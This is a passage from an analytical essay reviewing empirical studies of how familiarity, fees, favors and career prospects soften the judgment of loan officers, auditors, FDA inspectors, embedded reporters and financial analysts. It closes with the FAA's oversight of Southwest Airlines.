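A successor is a threat only if they can prove what their predecessor knew. *Costs of Job Rotation* (Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri, 2020) studies loans for which such proof hardly existed. A state-owned Indian bank lent to farmers who kept no financial records and paid no taxes, so its loan officers relied on personal impressions, such as whether a farmer was honest or had relatives who would help in a bad season. Each loan was due in full after exactly twelve months. The bank moved officers after about three years, so a loan made late in an officer's term fell due under someone else.

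Loans made in the last six months of an officer's expected term were 10% more likely to default than earlier loans. The increase was 18% for the last three months and 22% for the last month. Loans also did worse if the officer was due to move before the loan matured but stayed. In those cases no relationship had ended and no knowledge had been lost, so the most likely cause is that officers chose borrowers less carefully when they expected someone else to deal with any default.

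Officers behaved differently when a record did exist. The bank's files showed whether a farmer had defaulted before, and officers nearing the end of their term were less likely to lend to past defaulters than officers at the beginning. As their departure approached, officers became stricter about what a successor could look up and more careless about what only they could judge. The successor effect is weakest where judgment is hard to check, which is also where the familiarity threat is greatest. In an audit, a partner's notes will show whether anyone counted the stock, but may not show why the partner believed the finance director.

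The new officers may have neglected these loans as well. Among loans that passed from one officer to another, default was more common the longer the new officer had been in charge, although the bank's data cannot show how much each officer was to blame. Borrowers who had dealt with the departing officer before the loan were affected no more than others, so losing a familiar lender does not seem to explain the defaults.

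## Factory inspectors, plant auditors and embedded war reporters

Loan officers and audit partners usually know roughly when someone will replace them, but factory inspectors often don't, because a scheduling office chooses who will go before each visit. The same inspector may visit a factory twice in a row and then a new one may come, in no fixed order. If the office chooses for reasons unrelated to the factory's condition, researchers can compare what returning and new inspectors report about the same site.

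### Returning auditors at supplier factories

Clothing, toy and electronics brands buy many of their goods from factories they don't own. To protect their reputations, they require these suppliers to follow a code of conduct, and "social auditors" check working hours, wages and safety. These checks can fail badly. In 2012, weeks after social auditors certified a factory in Pakistan, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped behind locked exits.

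Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analyzed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One large auditing firm carried out all the audits between 2004 and 2009, about 70% of them in China. Auditors checked a list of yes-or-no items, such as whether an exit was blocked or the factory paid less than the minimum wage, and found an average of 6.5 violations per audit.

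In 15% of the audits, at least one member of the team had audited the factory before. These teams reported 4% fewer violations than other teams, or about one fewer violation for every four audits. Who paid for the audit made about twice as much difference, with auditors reporting 8% fewer violations when the factory or an intermediary such as an agent paid than when the buyer did.

Simply comparing returning auditors with new ones would have been misleading. Factories tend to fix what auditors find, and the average number of violations fell from 9.1 in a factory's first audit to 5.0 in its fourth. A returning auditor never conducts the first audit, so returning auditors would seem lenient even if they were just as strict. Short and colleagues therefore compared each factory only with itself and adjusted for how many audits it had already had, whether the visit was a narrower follow-up, team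 size and calendar year.

Managers at the auditing firm told the researchers that they chose auditors by language, availability and the need for a qualified team leader. Few of the managers interviewed, who included some from other firms, worried about sending an auditor back to the same factory. Several saw an advantage, since an auditor who knows the place can finish sooner. This suggests that repeat visits probably depended on convenience rather than the factory's condition, but the evidence is mainly what managers said. The researchers' strictest statistical check on assignment covered auditors' training and years of service, not whether they had visited before. The researchers accept that unmeasured differences could remain and call for randomized experiments.

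The effect of returning is also less secure than the effect of payment, as the results for parts of the sample show:

| Audits included | Number of audits | Team member had been there before | Factory or intermediary paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| All audits | 16,795 | 4% fewer violations | 8% fewer violations |
| Teams of two or more | 10,648 | 3% fewer, not significant | 7% fewer |
| Without each factory's first audit | 9,266 | 3% fewer, not significant | 9% fewer |

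Short and colleagues call their results robust because the estimates stay similar, which is fair for payment. But the estimate for returning auditors shrinks by about a third in both smaller samples, and chance alone would produce a difference that large more than a quarter of the time. The sample without first audits provides the closest comparison, because every visit in it could have had a returning auditor. Returning auditors probably report slightly fewer violations, but the difference could be zero.

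Experience on the job, by contrast, increased the number of violations auditors reported. The model predicts 6.1 violations when the longest-serving member of the team has worked for the firm for two years and 6.7 when that person has worked there for six. This counts against one innocent explanation for returning auditors' lower counts, that they have learned which violations are trivial. Auditors who had learned that would let trivial violations pass at every factory, not only at those they had visited before.

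Other explanations remain. Returning auditors may look mainly where they found problems last time, which is a form of habituation. They may have come to like the managers or share their outlook. Managers who know an auditor may also feel bold enough to offer a bribe. Short and colleagues raise all these possibilities and say their data cannot identify which is at work. The study can separate the effects of money and familiarity because it measured, for the same audits, who paid and who had been there before.

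Violation counts are also hard to interpret because nobody knows how many violations there really were. A returning auditor who reports six where a stranger would have reported seven may have missed one, excused one, or correctly judged that the factory had fixed it. The yes-or-no items may also hide some softening, because they leave less room for sympathy than a question like whether old stock has kept its value.

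### Medical device plants and later recalls

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects plants that make medical devices, such as pacemakers and surgical tools. Manufacturers may have to recall devices that turn out to be faulty, so researchers can use recalls as an outcome that inspectors don't record themselves. George Ball, one of the researchers who used recall data, said in Cutting Tool Engineering's *UI study* that fewer violations may simply mean better conditions, while recalls are hard to manipulate.

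*Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) linked inspections to later recalls. It covered 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls over seven years, according to the publisher's release, INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017). After each inspection, the FDA classified the plant as needing official action, only voluntary correction, or no action. Plants that get clean results from a good inspector should have fewer recalls afterwards.

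Clean inspection results predicted a plant's recall risk on an inspector's first visit. On repeat visits, the results were "not nearly as predictive", Ball told Outsourcing-Pharma (*Rotating FDA inspections at manufacturers to reduce medical device recall rate*, 2017). He added that a plant's recall risk rose with repeat visits from the same inspector, whatever the inspection result.

The online appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* estimates these effects on the recall hazard, the rate at which plants that have gone a given time without a recall then have one. In a version of the model that used every inspection, each further visit by the same investigator was associated with a hazard about 20% higher at plants that needed official action and about 40% higher at plants with a clean result. Risk therefore rose fastest where the investigator had found nothing seriously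 wrong, and after a few visits a clean result did little to predict future recalls. Citeline's *BFFs With FDA?*, a trade press report, reports a 57% increase in the recall hazard after an investigator's third audit of a firm.

Few investigators returned often, however. Of the 4,767 inspections, 3,197 were an investigator's first visit to the plant, 1,285 were a second and only 285 were a third or later. Estimates for long relationships therefore depend heavily on the assumption that each visit adds the same amount of risk.

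The FDA did not assign investigators at random. It might have sent the same person back to plants that were already in trouble, which would make familiarity look dangerous. Ball and colleagues checked for this and found that neither a plant's recent recalls nor its previous inspection result significantly predicted how often an investigator had been there. Investigators did return more often to plants whose devices needed the FDA's premarket approval, which applies to the riskiest products, and the researchers adjusted for this in their recall models. The effect of repeat visits also remained when they looked only at routine inspections, and when they compared each investigator only with himself or herself. Plants could still differ in ways that the records don't contain.

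An investigator who knows a plant well might also find more faults and prompt more recalls, which would make the extra recalls a sign of good work. But then bad results from that investigator should predict recalls better than a stranger's, and clean results should be more reliable, and the opposite happened.

Investigators familiar with a plant were about as likely as new ones to conclude that it needed official action, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest difference. If the plants' risk was rising while the share of severe results stayed the same, investigators must have been missing or tolerating more problems than before. A regulator that monitored only that share would not have noticed the change.

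Enno Siemsen, another of the researchers, suggested to Cutting Tool Engineering that familiarity also lets plant managers relax their standards. Managers who know what an investigator checks can neglect the rest, even if that investigator is as strict as ever. This differs from softer judgment by the investigator because conditions at the plant get worse, but rotating investigators would help with both.

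In 73% of repeat visits, the same investigator had also made the previous inspection, while in the other 27% a colleague had inspected the plant in between. Each additional back-to-back visit was associated with a recall hazard about 22% higher, but each additional visit after a colleague's was associated with a hazard about 40% lower. An investigator who already knows the plant may do better than a stranger if someone else has inspected it in between. This would fit habituation, because a colleague's report can draw the returning investigator's attention to what they had stopped noticing. It would also fit plants keeping their standards up because they can't predict who is coming.

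This result rests on only 423 visits, and the size of the estimate varies widely between versions of the model. It also seems to conflict with the Chinese study of returning audit partners, but the clients in that study may have had some say in which partner returned, while device plants don't choose their inspectors.

INFORMS reports that rotating investigators would prevent about 100 recalls a year, or 20%. That figure is a model projection, not a result observed after the FDA adopted such a schedule. It assumes that the link between repeat visits and recalls is entirely causal and that rotation would have no drawbacks, such as losing an investigator's knowledge of the plant.

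The plants do not hire the FDA's investigators, so this study separates the effect of familiarity from that of a client's money better than the supplier audits do. It does not separate the effect of liking the people at a plant from that of getting used to what goes on there, and investigators who hope to work for a manufacturer still have a financial reason to be agreeable.

### Random assignment and second measurements in Gujarat

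In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants that pollute heavily must submit an environmental audit every year. The plant chooses and pays the auditor, who visits in three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement in a two-year randomized trial at 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

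Half the plants continued as before. For the other half, the trial changed four things:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the cost of the work.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges measured the same pollutants again at a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.
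- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to these second measurements earned more.

The second measurements, called backchecks, showed that the ordinary audits were very inaccurate. Auditors under the old arrangement reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found 59% above it. Auditors placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, where the colleges found 19%. The auditors were apparently inventing figures that complied with the law without looking too good. Many may never have taken a reading, since plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that would have cost up to about 40,000 to do properly.

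Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old arrangement falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new arrangement cut that figure by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Plants under the new arrangement also polluted less. The reductions were concentrated among the worst polluters, which faced the harshest penalties.

Plants were randomly assigned to the new arrangement, so the result can't be put down to differences that already existed between them. More honest auditors may still have volunteered for the scheme, but some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit at a plant under the new arrangement. Firms were therefore able to report accurately and chose where to do so. Moral seduction is an unlikely explanation, since it is hard to invent a pollution reading without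 noticing.

We can learn much less about closeness from the trial. The researchers assigned auditors at random, so plants could not choose someone they already knew, and any friendship or habituation ended along with the financial dependence. The sample was too small to test the four changes separately. Duflo and colleagues do have some evidence on money, because pay for accuracy began only in the second year. Reported pollution at the plants with assigned auditors then rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation, while reports from the other plants did not change. Auditors had little time to grow close to their assigned plants in either year, so the increase probably reflects the incentive. But this comparison over time lacks the protection of random assignment.

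Gujarat already had a rotation rule that barred an audit firm from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row. Each team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and the regulator could strip dishonest auditors of their certificates. Auditors still routinely filed false reports. Limiting tenure does little good if the next auditor also depends on the plant for payment and nobody checks the readings. Gujarat's experience doesn't show that such a limit is useless when auditors are paid independently.

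### What a second measurement can catch

A second measurement reveals a reviewer's error whatever its cause. Reviewers who have taken a bribe, come to like the plant manager or stopped noticing a smoking chimney will all report figures that are too low. A second measurement also gives proof of what an earlier reviewer should have found, which the Indian loan officers' successors lacked.

A single audit reading below the college's is weak evidence of dishonesty, because pollution changes from day to day and the median second measurement came ten days after the audit. But if an auditor's readings are lower at plant after plant, chance is an unlikely explanation. The researchers used this logic to set pay in the second year, averaging each auditor's differences across pollutants and paying the most accurate half the most.

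The threat of a check may also affect work outside the scheme. Toward the end of the trial, the colleges began checking plants under the old arrangement too. Audit firms that had recently been checked this way reported more accurately at other plants under that arrangement. Duflo and colleagues treat this result as tentative, but it suggests that checking a small share of a reviewer's work could improve the rest.

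The new arrangement did not end false reporting. Auditors still reported 39% of plants as just below the particle limit, compared with 14% in the second measurements. The researchers also warn that, over a longer period, the checkers might begin colluding with the auditors. Checkers who return to the same auditors year after year would also face a familiarity threat.

This method suits pollution because an instrument can measure it again. Whether a manager's explanation was convincing can't be measured that way, so the nearest equivalent is to give the same file to a second reviewer who does not know the first one's answer. Reviewers disagree even without bias, so a researcher would need many pairs of judgments to tell softening from ordinary disagreement. At supplier factories, auditors new to the site could visit unannounced soon after a returning auditor, to check whether the 3% or 4%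 of violations missing from the returning auditor's report were there.

### Reporters who lived with the troops

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Department of Defense placed several hundred reporters with military units. These embedded reporters ate, slept and traveled with the soldiers, and relied on them for transport and protection. They were closer to the soldiers than auditors are to the people they check, and depended on them even more than resident supervisors depend on the nuclear plants, airlines and banks where they work. The reporters' employers, not the army, paid their salaries, so payment by the people under review was not a factor.

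Michael Pfau and colleagues rated newspaper stories on features such as tone in a content analysis published in 2004. They found that embedded reporters wrote more favorably about the military than reporters who were not embedded. The embedded reporters' stories were also more "episodic", meaning that they described particular events and people, such as one platoon crossing a bridge, instead of the wider course of the war, such as whether the invasion plan was working. Michel Haigh, Pfau and colleagues found the same two differences in coverage of the occupation in a study published in 2006.

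The tone fits the familiarity threat, but the embedded reporters and their colleagues were judging different facts. A reporter traveling with a platoon sees tired young soldiers taking risks for one another, while a reporter in a Baghdad hospital sees civilians injured by the bombing. Even if both were perfectly fair, the first would write more warmly about the army. The framing suggests that this limited view matters, since a reporter who sees only one unit has little material for a thematic story, however critical he or she may be.

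A limited view can mislead readers as much as sympathy can, but it needs a different remedy. Replacing an embedded reporter after a month would reduce attachment to the unit, but the new reporter would see the same small part of the war. To show the wider picture, an editor would have to combine the embedded reporter's story with reports from elsewhere. Filling such gaps is harder when an auditor or inspector works alone, because readers of the report may not know which rooms the reviewer never entered.

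Selection is also a problem. The Department of Defense gave places to news organizations, which decided whom to send. Reporters who wanted to live with soldiers, or whose editors thought they would get on well with soldiers, may have been sympathetic from the start. Embedded reporters also agreed to ground rules about what they could publish, such as limits on revealing a unit's exact position. These rules could change a story without changing the reporter's opinion.

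Following the same reporters over time would help separate these explanations. If a limited view caused the favorable tone, the tone should fade once a reporter left the unit and began talking to other people. If affection for the soldiers caused it, it should last longer and appear in later stories about the army, including stories about events the reporter had not witnessed. Sympathy that predated the posting should show in earlier articles. Another test would be to compare how embedded and other reporters described the same event, such as a battle both had seen. A general comparison of the two groups' stories cannot separate the explanations, because the groups differed in both where they were and how they felt about the soldiers.

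## Securities and credit analysts, whose ratings can be checked against later events

Financial analysts, unlike war reporters, make predictions that later turn out right or wrong. Securities analysts at brokerage firms forecast listed companies' profits and recommend buying, holding or selling their shares. Credit analysts at rating agencies such as Moody's judge how likely a company is to repay its debts. Researchers can compare the forecasts with reported profits, the recommendations with share prices and the credit ratings with defaults. Several analysts usually cover the same company at the same time, so researchers can also compare an analyst who has a tie to it with one who has none.

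Ratings can affect the outcomes used to check them. A buy recommendation raises the share price, and a downgrade can raise the interest a company pays, which makes default more likely. Any single outcome also depends heavily on luck, so researchers need hundreds of ratings to detect a bias.

An analyst's judgment may soften because the analyst's employer earns fees from the company or because the analyst knows its managers, and the two influences can be hard to separate in practice. Jack Grubman, a star analyst at Citigroup, allegedly upgraded AT&T in exchange for help getting his twins into an elite Manhattan preschool. According to the International Business Times, the help was to come from Sandy Weill, then Citigroup's chairman and a member of AT&T's board. Weill denied any connection between the upgrade and the preschool.

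### Analysts whose employer sells the company's shares

When a company sells shares to the public, an investment bank underwrites the sale, organizing the offering and finding buyers for a fee. The same bank often employs analysts who publish opinions on the company. Michaely and Womack (1999), in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, describe the pressure on these analysts, who could earn bonuses two to four times as large as their colleagues' if they helped to win underwriting business. They also quote a Morgan Stanley memo, reported by the *Wall Street Journal* in 1992, that set out a policy that "we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients".

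Lin and McNichols (1998), in *Underwriting relationships, analysts' earnings forecasts and investment recommendations*, studied 2,400 offerings made between 1989 and 1994 by American companies that already had shares on the market. They paired each opinion from the lead underwriter's analyst with one on the same company, usually issued within 60 days, from an analyst whose bank had no part in its offerings.

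| Average opinion before the offering | Lead underwriter's analyst | Unaffiliated analyst |
|---|---|---|
| This year's profit, as a percentage of the share price | 7.04% | 7.09% |
| Next year's profit, as a percentage of the share price | 9.88% | 9.80% |
| Five-year growth rate of profits | 21.3% | 20.7% |
| Recommendation, from 1 (strong buy) to 5 (strong sell) | 1.74 | 2.10 |

Lead underwriters' analysts made almost the same profit forecasts as unaffiliated analysts and expected only slightly faster growth. But their recommendations were much more favorable. They advised investors to sell in 0.7% of cases, compared with 5.8% for the unaffiliated analysts.

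The groups therefore differed most where mistakes take longest to show. Anyone can check a profit forecast within a year, but a growth forecast takes five years to check, and a recommendation often has no stated time limit. The loan officers in India also relaxed mainly where their judgment was hard to check.

Michaely and Womack examined 214 buy recommendations on companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. Shares recommended by the lead underwriter's analyst did 5.3% worse on average over the following year than shares of similar-sized companies, while shares recommended by other analysts did 13.1% better. Of the 14 leading underwriters, 12 did better with recommendations on other banks' new companies than on their own, so lack of skill does not explain the gap. If both kinds of recommendation were equally good, a result that lopsided would occur by chance only about once in 150 tries.

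Lin and McNichols also measured returns after recommendations, but found no significant difference between the two groups. They compared opinions on the same set of companies, and stopped measuring returns when an analyst changed or dropped a recommendation. In Michaely and Womack's study, the underwriters and the other analysts often recommended different companies. An outside analyst could wait and pick a new company that was doing well, while companies expected their underwriter's analyst to cover them however they performed. Shares that outsiders recommended had risen 4.1% in the month before the recommendation, while those that underwriters recommended had fallen 1.6%. Some of the later gap in returns may therefore reflect the outsiders' freedom to choose companies, rather than underwriters' analysts judging the same facts more leniently.

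### Sincere optimism or deliberate flattery

Selection could make underwriters' analysts more favorable even if they all reported exactly what they thought. Companies may hire the bank whose analyst already thinks most highly of them, and banks may turn away companies that their analysts dislike. Lin and McNichols quote an analyst who claimed to have turned down two deals for every one that the bank Salomon had done.

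Three years before an offering, lead underwriters' analysts were more favorable by about 0.2 points on the five-point scale. The gap widened to about 0.5 in the year before the offering and the six months after it, then shrank to about 0.1 by the end of the second year. This peak fits selection, in which companies choose the underwriter whose analyst already favors them most, but it also fits deliberate flattery by analysts when there is a fee to win. A friendship that deepens over the years would not produce such a peak, although the averages for different periods cover different sets of companies.

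Investors' reactions give Lin and McNichols some reason to suspect flattery. In the three days around a "hold" recommendation, share prices did about 2.2 percentage points worse if the recommendation came from the lead underwriter's analyst. Investors apparently suspected that the analyst meant "sell". If those analysts were simply too optimistic about everything, investors should have reacted less to their buy recommendations, but they did not.

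Michaely and Womack consider another explanation in which analysts are sincere, taken from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo. Analysts may see their own bank's companies the way parents see their children, as special cases to which the usual odds don't apply. An analyst who helped sell a share at $18 will also find it easy to believe that it is a bargain at $14. This resembles moral seduction, since the analyst is defending an earlier decision.

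Michaely and Womack described their results to 31 finance professionals to choose between the explanations. Of the 26 who replied, 23 thought conflict of interest explained the bias better than honest overvaluation, including 10 of the 13 who worked in investment banking. The bankers gave this answer even though it reflects badly on their own trade. But the respondents were guessing at other people's motives, and Michaely and Womack accept that press coverage may have influenced the answers.

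Analysts' own opinions provide a better test than a poll. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?*, compared the recommendations and profit forecasts that analysts issued at the same time. An analyst who sincerely thinks too highly of a company should be too optimistic in both. One who wants to flatter the company or generate trading can inflate the recommendation and keep the forecast accurate. The inflated recommendation affects small investors, who follow recommendations and not forecasts.

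By this test, the American analysts look insincere, since their recommendations were kinder but their near-term forecasts were not, though they might honestly have agreed with other analysts about next year and been more hopeful about the next decade. *Equity Underwriting Relationships and Analyst Independence in Europe* reports that underwriters' analysts were more optimistic about client companies than about others in both their forecasts and their recommendations, as sincere admirers would be. It also suggests that they did this to keep the banking business, so optimism in both doesn't settle whether analysts are sincere.

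### What changed after the settlement

In 2002 and 2003, leading American investment banks reached a $1.4 billion settlement over their research with the SEC and New York attorney general Eliot Spitzer. New rules separated analysts from the underwriting business, so research departments could no longer earn investment banking fees. Kadan and colleagues (2009), among others, found that recommendations were less biased afterward.

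The settlement removed much of the financial tie, but the analysts still talked to the same managers. If fondness for those managers had caused most of the bias, the bias should have persisted. The improvement is therefore evidence that money mattered more, though it is not conclusive, because share prices had collapsed since 2000 and analysts had other reasons to become cautious.

The separation also had a drawback, as many brokerages spent less on research once it could no longer earn banking fees, according to the International Business Times. The number of American companies with any analyst coverage fell from about 4,400 in 2000 to about 3,600 in 2003, then recovered to 4,285 as analysts set up on their own. Much of the drop came before the new rules could have had their full effect, so the market crash probably explains some of it.

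### Favors from executives

Managers can also influence an analyst without paying the analyst's employer. Westphal and Clement (2008), in *Sociopolitical Dynamics in Relations Between Top Managers and Security Analysts*, surveyed analysts about the favors executives did for them. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *Business professors show that one good turn elicits better stock ratings* (2007), 63% of the analysts reported receiving favors. The most common favor was an introduction to a top manager at another firm, at 28% of the total, followed by career advice at 20%. Others included meeting an analyst's clients, advising on a personal matter, recommending the analyst for a job and helping with admission to a private club.

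After a company reported poor results, analysts who had received at least two favors were half as likely to downgrade it as colleagues who had received none. Favors also reduced the likelihood of a downgrade by 65% after a company bought a business outside its core markets, which Wall Street generally dislikes. Executives did more favors the further their company had fallen short of its profit forecast. The students in Munich responded similarly to gifts.

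Some executives also stopped returning calls or answering questions from analysts who had downgraded their company. Westphal and Clement found evidence that this retaliation deters other analysts from giving negative ratings too. The threat is serious because, according to a Business Insider article on analysts' careers, investors listen to analysts partly for their unusual access to management.

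Westphal and Clement controlled for how much analysts and executives socialized, so the favors seem to have had an effect beyond ordinary friendliness. But executives chose whom to help, so the survey overstates the effect of favors if they preferred analysts who were already sympathetic, and understates it if they focused on analysts who were about to downgrade.

Some favors could also improve an analyst's work. Jonathan Stokes of the CFA Institute, which sets a code of ethics for analysts, told the International Business Times that talking to a company's suppliers is part of the job. An analyst who knows the industry better may see that one bad quarter doesn't matter and rightly leave the rating alone. To distinguish that analyst from one who avoids a downgrade out of gratitude, researchers would have to track what happened to each company afterward.

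Investors can allow for underwriting ties more easily than for favors. Anyone can look up which bank sold a company's shares, and investors treated those banks' "hold" recommendations with suspicion, but few will know that a chief executive helped an analyst join a club. Sheryl Skolnick, a health-care analyst, told the International Business Times that nobody had ever done her such a favor and that analysts had become much less cozy with management. She added that analysts who lose their jobs often call company managers for career help, which gives analysts a reason to stay on good terms with managers even when they are receiving no favors.

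### Analysts and executives from the same university

A personal tie can also make an analyst more accurate. Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy (2010), in *Sell-Side School Ties*, found that analysts' stock recommendations earned up to 6.60% a year more when the analyst had an educational link to a senior officer of the company, such as having attended the same university. If the analysts had mostly been flattering their fellow alumni, those recommendations should have done worse.

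A change in American law suggests that the school-tie advantage came from companies giving selected analysts important information first. Regulation Fair Disclosure, which the SEC adopted in 2000, requires companies to release such information to everyone at once. The advantage was 9.36% a year before the rule and nearly zero afterward. In the United Kingdom, where the rules on selective disclosure did not change, the advantage remained large.

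The rule did not end analysts' acquaintance with former classmates, so the ties had apparently given them private information rather than a better sense of the managers' character. Once the information stopped, the connected analysts' recommendations were no worse than other analysts'. If the ties had also made them more lenient, losing the information should have exposed that. This suggests that the ties themselves did little to soften their judgment, at least on average.

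However, two people who attended the same university may never have met and may owe each other nothing. The study is therefore better evidence about access than about close friendship or returned favors. The gain for connected analysts and their clients also came at the expense of investors who didn't have the information.

### Credit analysts and their next employers

Companies usually pay the agencies that rate them, which gives credit rating agencies the same conflict of interest as auditors. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) examines borrowers whose loans become more expensive if their rating falls. When the extra cost was one standard deviation higher, the agency was 0.67 percentage points less likely to downgrade the borrower in a given quarter, a reduction of 26%. The analysis accounts for changes in borrowers' quality and compares loans over time. An agency concerned only with accuracy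 should not be less willing to downgrade these borrowers, since a higher interest bill makes default more likely.

Such leniency can occur even if no one at the agency likes the borrower, but individual analysts do influence ratings. An analyst deals directly with the company's managers and proposes a rating, and a committee then votes on it. Some analysts consistently lean toward higher or lower ratings in ways that the company, the date and the agency do not explain.

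Analysts may also hope to work for a company they rate. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, studied credit analysts who went on to work for companies they rated, and compared their ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. Suppose two agencies give a company the same rating. One agency's analyst then raises it by one step and takes a job at the company, while the other agency leaves its rating unchanged. If the company had become safer, the other agency would probably have raised its rating too.

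Cornaggia and colleagues found that credit analysts who went to work for companies they rated had inflated those companies' ratings before moving. Those ratings also became less informative, judging by the market's view of the companies' credit. They found no evidence that the same analysts inflated ratings of other companies.

The comparison also removes any fixed difference between analysts and agencies. If an analyst had always admired a company, the gap between the two agencies' ratings would have been there from the start instead of widening. But an analyst whose admiration grew could have raised the rating sincerely and then applied for a job. A company might also prefer to hire somebody who had recently rated it well. The timing points to a job offer or the hope of one, which would count as self-interest under the accountants' code, but sincere enthusiasm could contribute.

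The main concern with former auditors was what happens after they join the client, but with analysts the problem comes earlier, while they are still judging their future employer. A rule making analysts wait before joining a company they have rated would address this directly. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 instead requires rating agencies to disclose such moves and review the ratings involved, so the check comes after investors have relied on those ratings.

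Elisabeth Kempf's research gives a more favorable picture of these career moves. In *The Job Rating Game* (2019), a summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, she links the careers of 245 Moody's analysts to 24,406 ratings, made from 2000 to 2009, of securitized debt, which is backed by pools of loans such as mortgages. Of the analysts, 27% later joined a prestigious investment bank that underwrote deals Moody's rated. ProMarket reports that those who left for investment banks had been more accurate than their peers.

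One reason may be that banks hire analysts for their expertise. If analysts know this, the prospect of a better job gives them a reason to study harder and rate more carefully. Banks may also pick people who were already good, in which case the prospect of a job didn't improve anyone's work. Either way, Kempf's result doesn't contradict that of Cornaggia and colleagues. An analyst who rates thirty issuers accurately and one future employer too generously can be very accurate on average and still mislead the investors who lend to that employer.

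Analysts who stay at the agency still face pressure to be lenient. Kisgen, Osborn and Reuter (2016), in *Analyst Promotions within Credit Rating Agencies*, found that Moody's was more likely to promote accurate analysts but less likely to promote those who downgraded often.

### When closeness informs and when it flatters

An underwriter's ties to a company can both inform its analysts and make them reluctant to give bad news. These analysts often helped to examine the company before its shares went on sale, so they could learn things that outsiders didn't know. In the second year after an offering, a "strong buy" from the lead underwriter's analyst raised the share price by 1.4 percentage points more than one from an unaffiliated analyst. Investors seem to have believed that the lead analysts were better informed. But they also treated these analysts' hold ratings as disguised sell recommendations.

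School ties raised the chance of noticing something, while underwriting fees, favors and job prospects lowered the chance of reporting it, and perhaps of judging it serious. The difference seems to depend on how much the analyst could lose by giving an unwelcome verdict. A sell recommendation may disappoint a fellow alumnus, but an executive who has done the analyst favors can stop doing them, and a prospective employer can decide not to hire the analyst. When analysts have a lot to lose, knowing more doesn't necessarily make their public ratings more accurate, because they can keep what they know private.

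Average accuracy can hide softened judgment, because the softening may affect only a few negative ratings of the companies that matter most to the analyst. A fairer test compares an analyst's ratings of those companies with the same analyst's ratings of others, as Cornaggia and colleagues did, and checks downgrades separately from upgrades.

Most of this evidence concerns fees, favors and careers, so we can learn little from it about whether judgment softens with years of service alone. Executives who change companies could help to separate the effect of a personal relationship from the effect of knowing a company well. If an analyst follows an executive to the new company, the relationship continues but most of the analyst's knowledge of the old company becomes irrelevant. Ratings of the new company that are kinder than other analysts' and less accurate would point to loyalty, while ratings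 that are kinder and more accurate would suggest that knowing the executive is useful in itself.

Rotation rules allow another test. In the European Union, Regulation 1060/2009 limits a lead credit analyst to four years with the same rated company. Two or three agencies often rate the same company and change analysts at different times, so an analyst who stays at one agency can serve as a comparison for a new analyst at another. If the departing analyst had softened, the newcomer's ratings should be lower and better at predicting default. Lower ratings alone would not show softening, since a newcomer who knows little about the company may just be cautious.

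## Case reports of inspectors and auditors stationed at the firms they watched

Some reviewers spend every working day on one company, often in an office on its premises. Nuclear inspectors have desks at power plants. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Bank Regulation* describes regulators permanently placed at certain large banks, an arrangement that AI companies have since cited as a model for outside evaluators. Researchers have rarely measured how such postings affect judgment, so most of the evidence comes from inquiries into failures.

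### The maintenance supervisor at Southwest Airlines

In 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost a large part of its fuselage at 24,000 feet, and one person died. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) later ordered airlines to check older 737s regularly for fuselage cracks. On March 14, 2007, Southwest Airlines discovered that 46 of its planes had missed these checks, and the next day it told the FAA supervisor who oversaw its maintenance. FAA rules required Southwest to ground the planes, but the supervisor instead encouraged the airline to report the violation through a voluntary program that spares airlines a penalty.

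The planes made 1,451 more flights over eight days, carrying about 145,000 passengers, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008). Two FAA inspectors and some Southwest officials reported that the supervisor had knowingly let the planes keep flying. When Southwest inspected them, it found cracks in five.

The inspector general concluded that the FAA office whose job was to oversee Southwest had developed an "overly collaborative relationship" with the airline. The office was in Irving, Texas, next to Southwest's headquarters city of Dallas, so the supervisor did not work among the people under review. But one of the supervisor's former subordinates had gone from FAA inspector to Southwest manager in two weeks, and ran both the airline's compliance with safety orders and its voluntary reporting program.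 The inspector general did not report how long the supervisor had held the post, so we can't tell from this case whether judgment softens with tenure.

Nobody caught the violation earlier because FAA inspectors had not reviewed Southwest's system for complying with safety orders since 1999 and had not done 21 key inspections for at least five years. This was partly a national problem, since a 2005 audit found that inspectors had skipped 26% of the inspections planned under the FAA's main oversight program. But the backlog does not explain why a supervisor who knew about the 46 planes let them fly.

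Orders from above are a weaker explanation, because nobody is reported to have told the supervisor to overlook the missed checks. However, in 2003 the FAA had begun a customer service initiative that treated airlines, not passengers, as its customers, and the inspector general thought this had harmed oversight. Managers were also slow to act. An internal review had established the supervisor's role by April 2007, but the FAA didn't begin enforcement against Southwest until November. The inspector general reported no payment or job offer to the supervisor. Closeness to the airline is therefore the best explanation for those eight days, but this is an inference, because the inspector general's account doesn't include the supervisor's own reasons.

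The FAA moved the supervisor to another office, but Creedy (2020), in *Audit finds poor FAA oversight of Southwest put passengers at risk*, reports that a later government audit again found the agency's oversight of the airline ineffective. Because the weakness persisted after the supervisor's move, one person's friendships are unlikely to explain it. Southwest told Fronteras Desk, an Arizona public radio outlet, that any suggestion it would tolerate lower standards was "absolutely unfounded".

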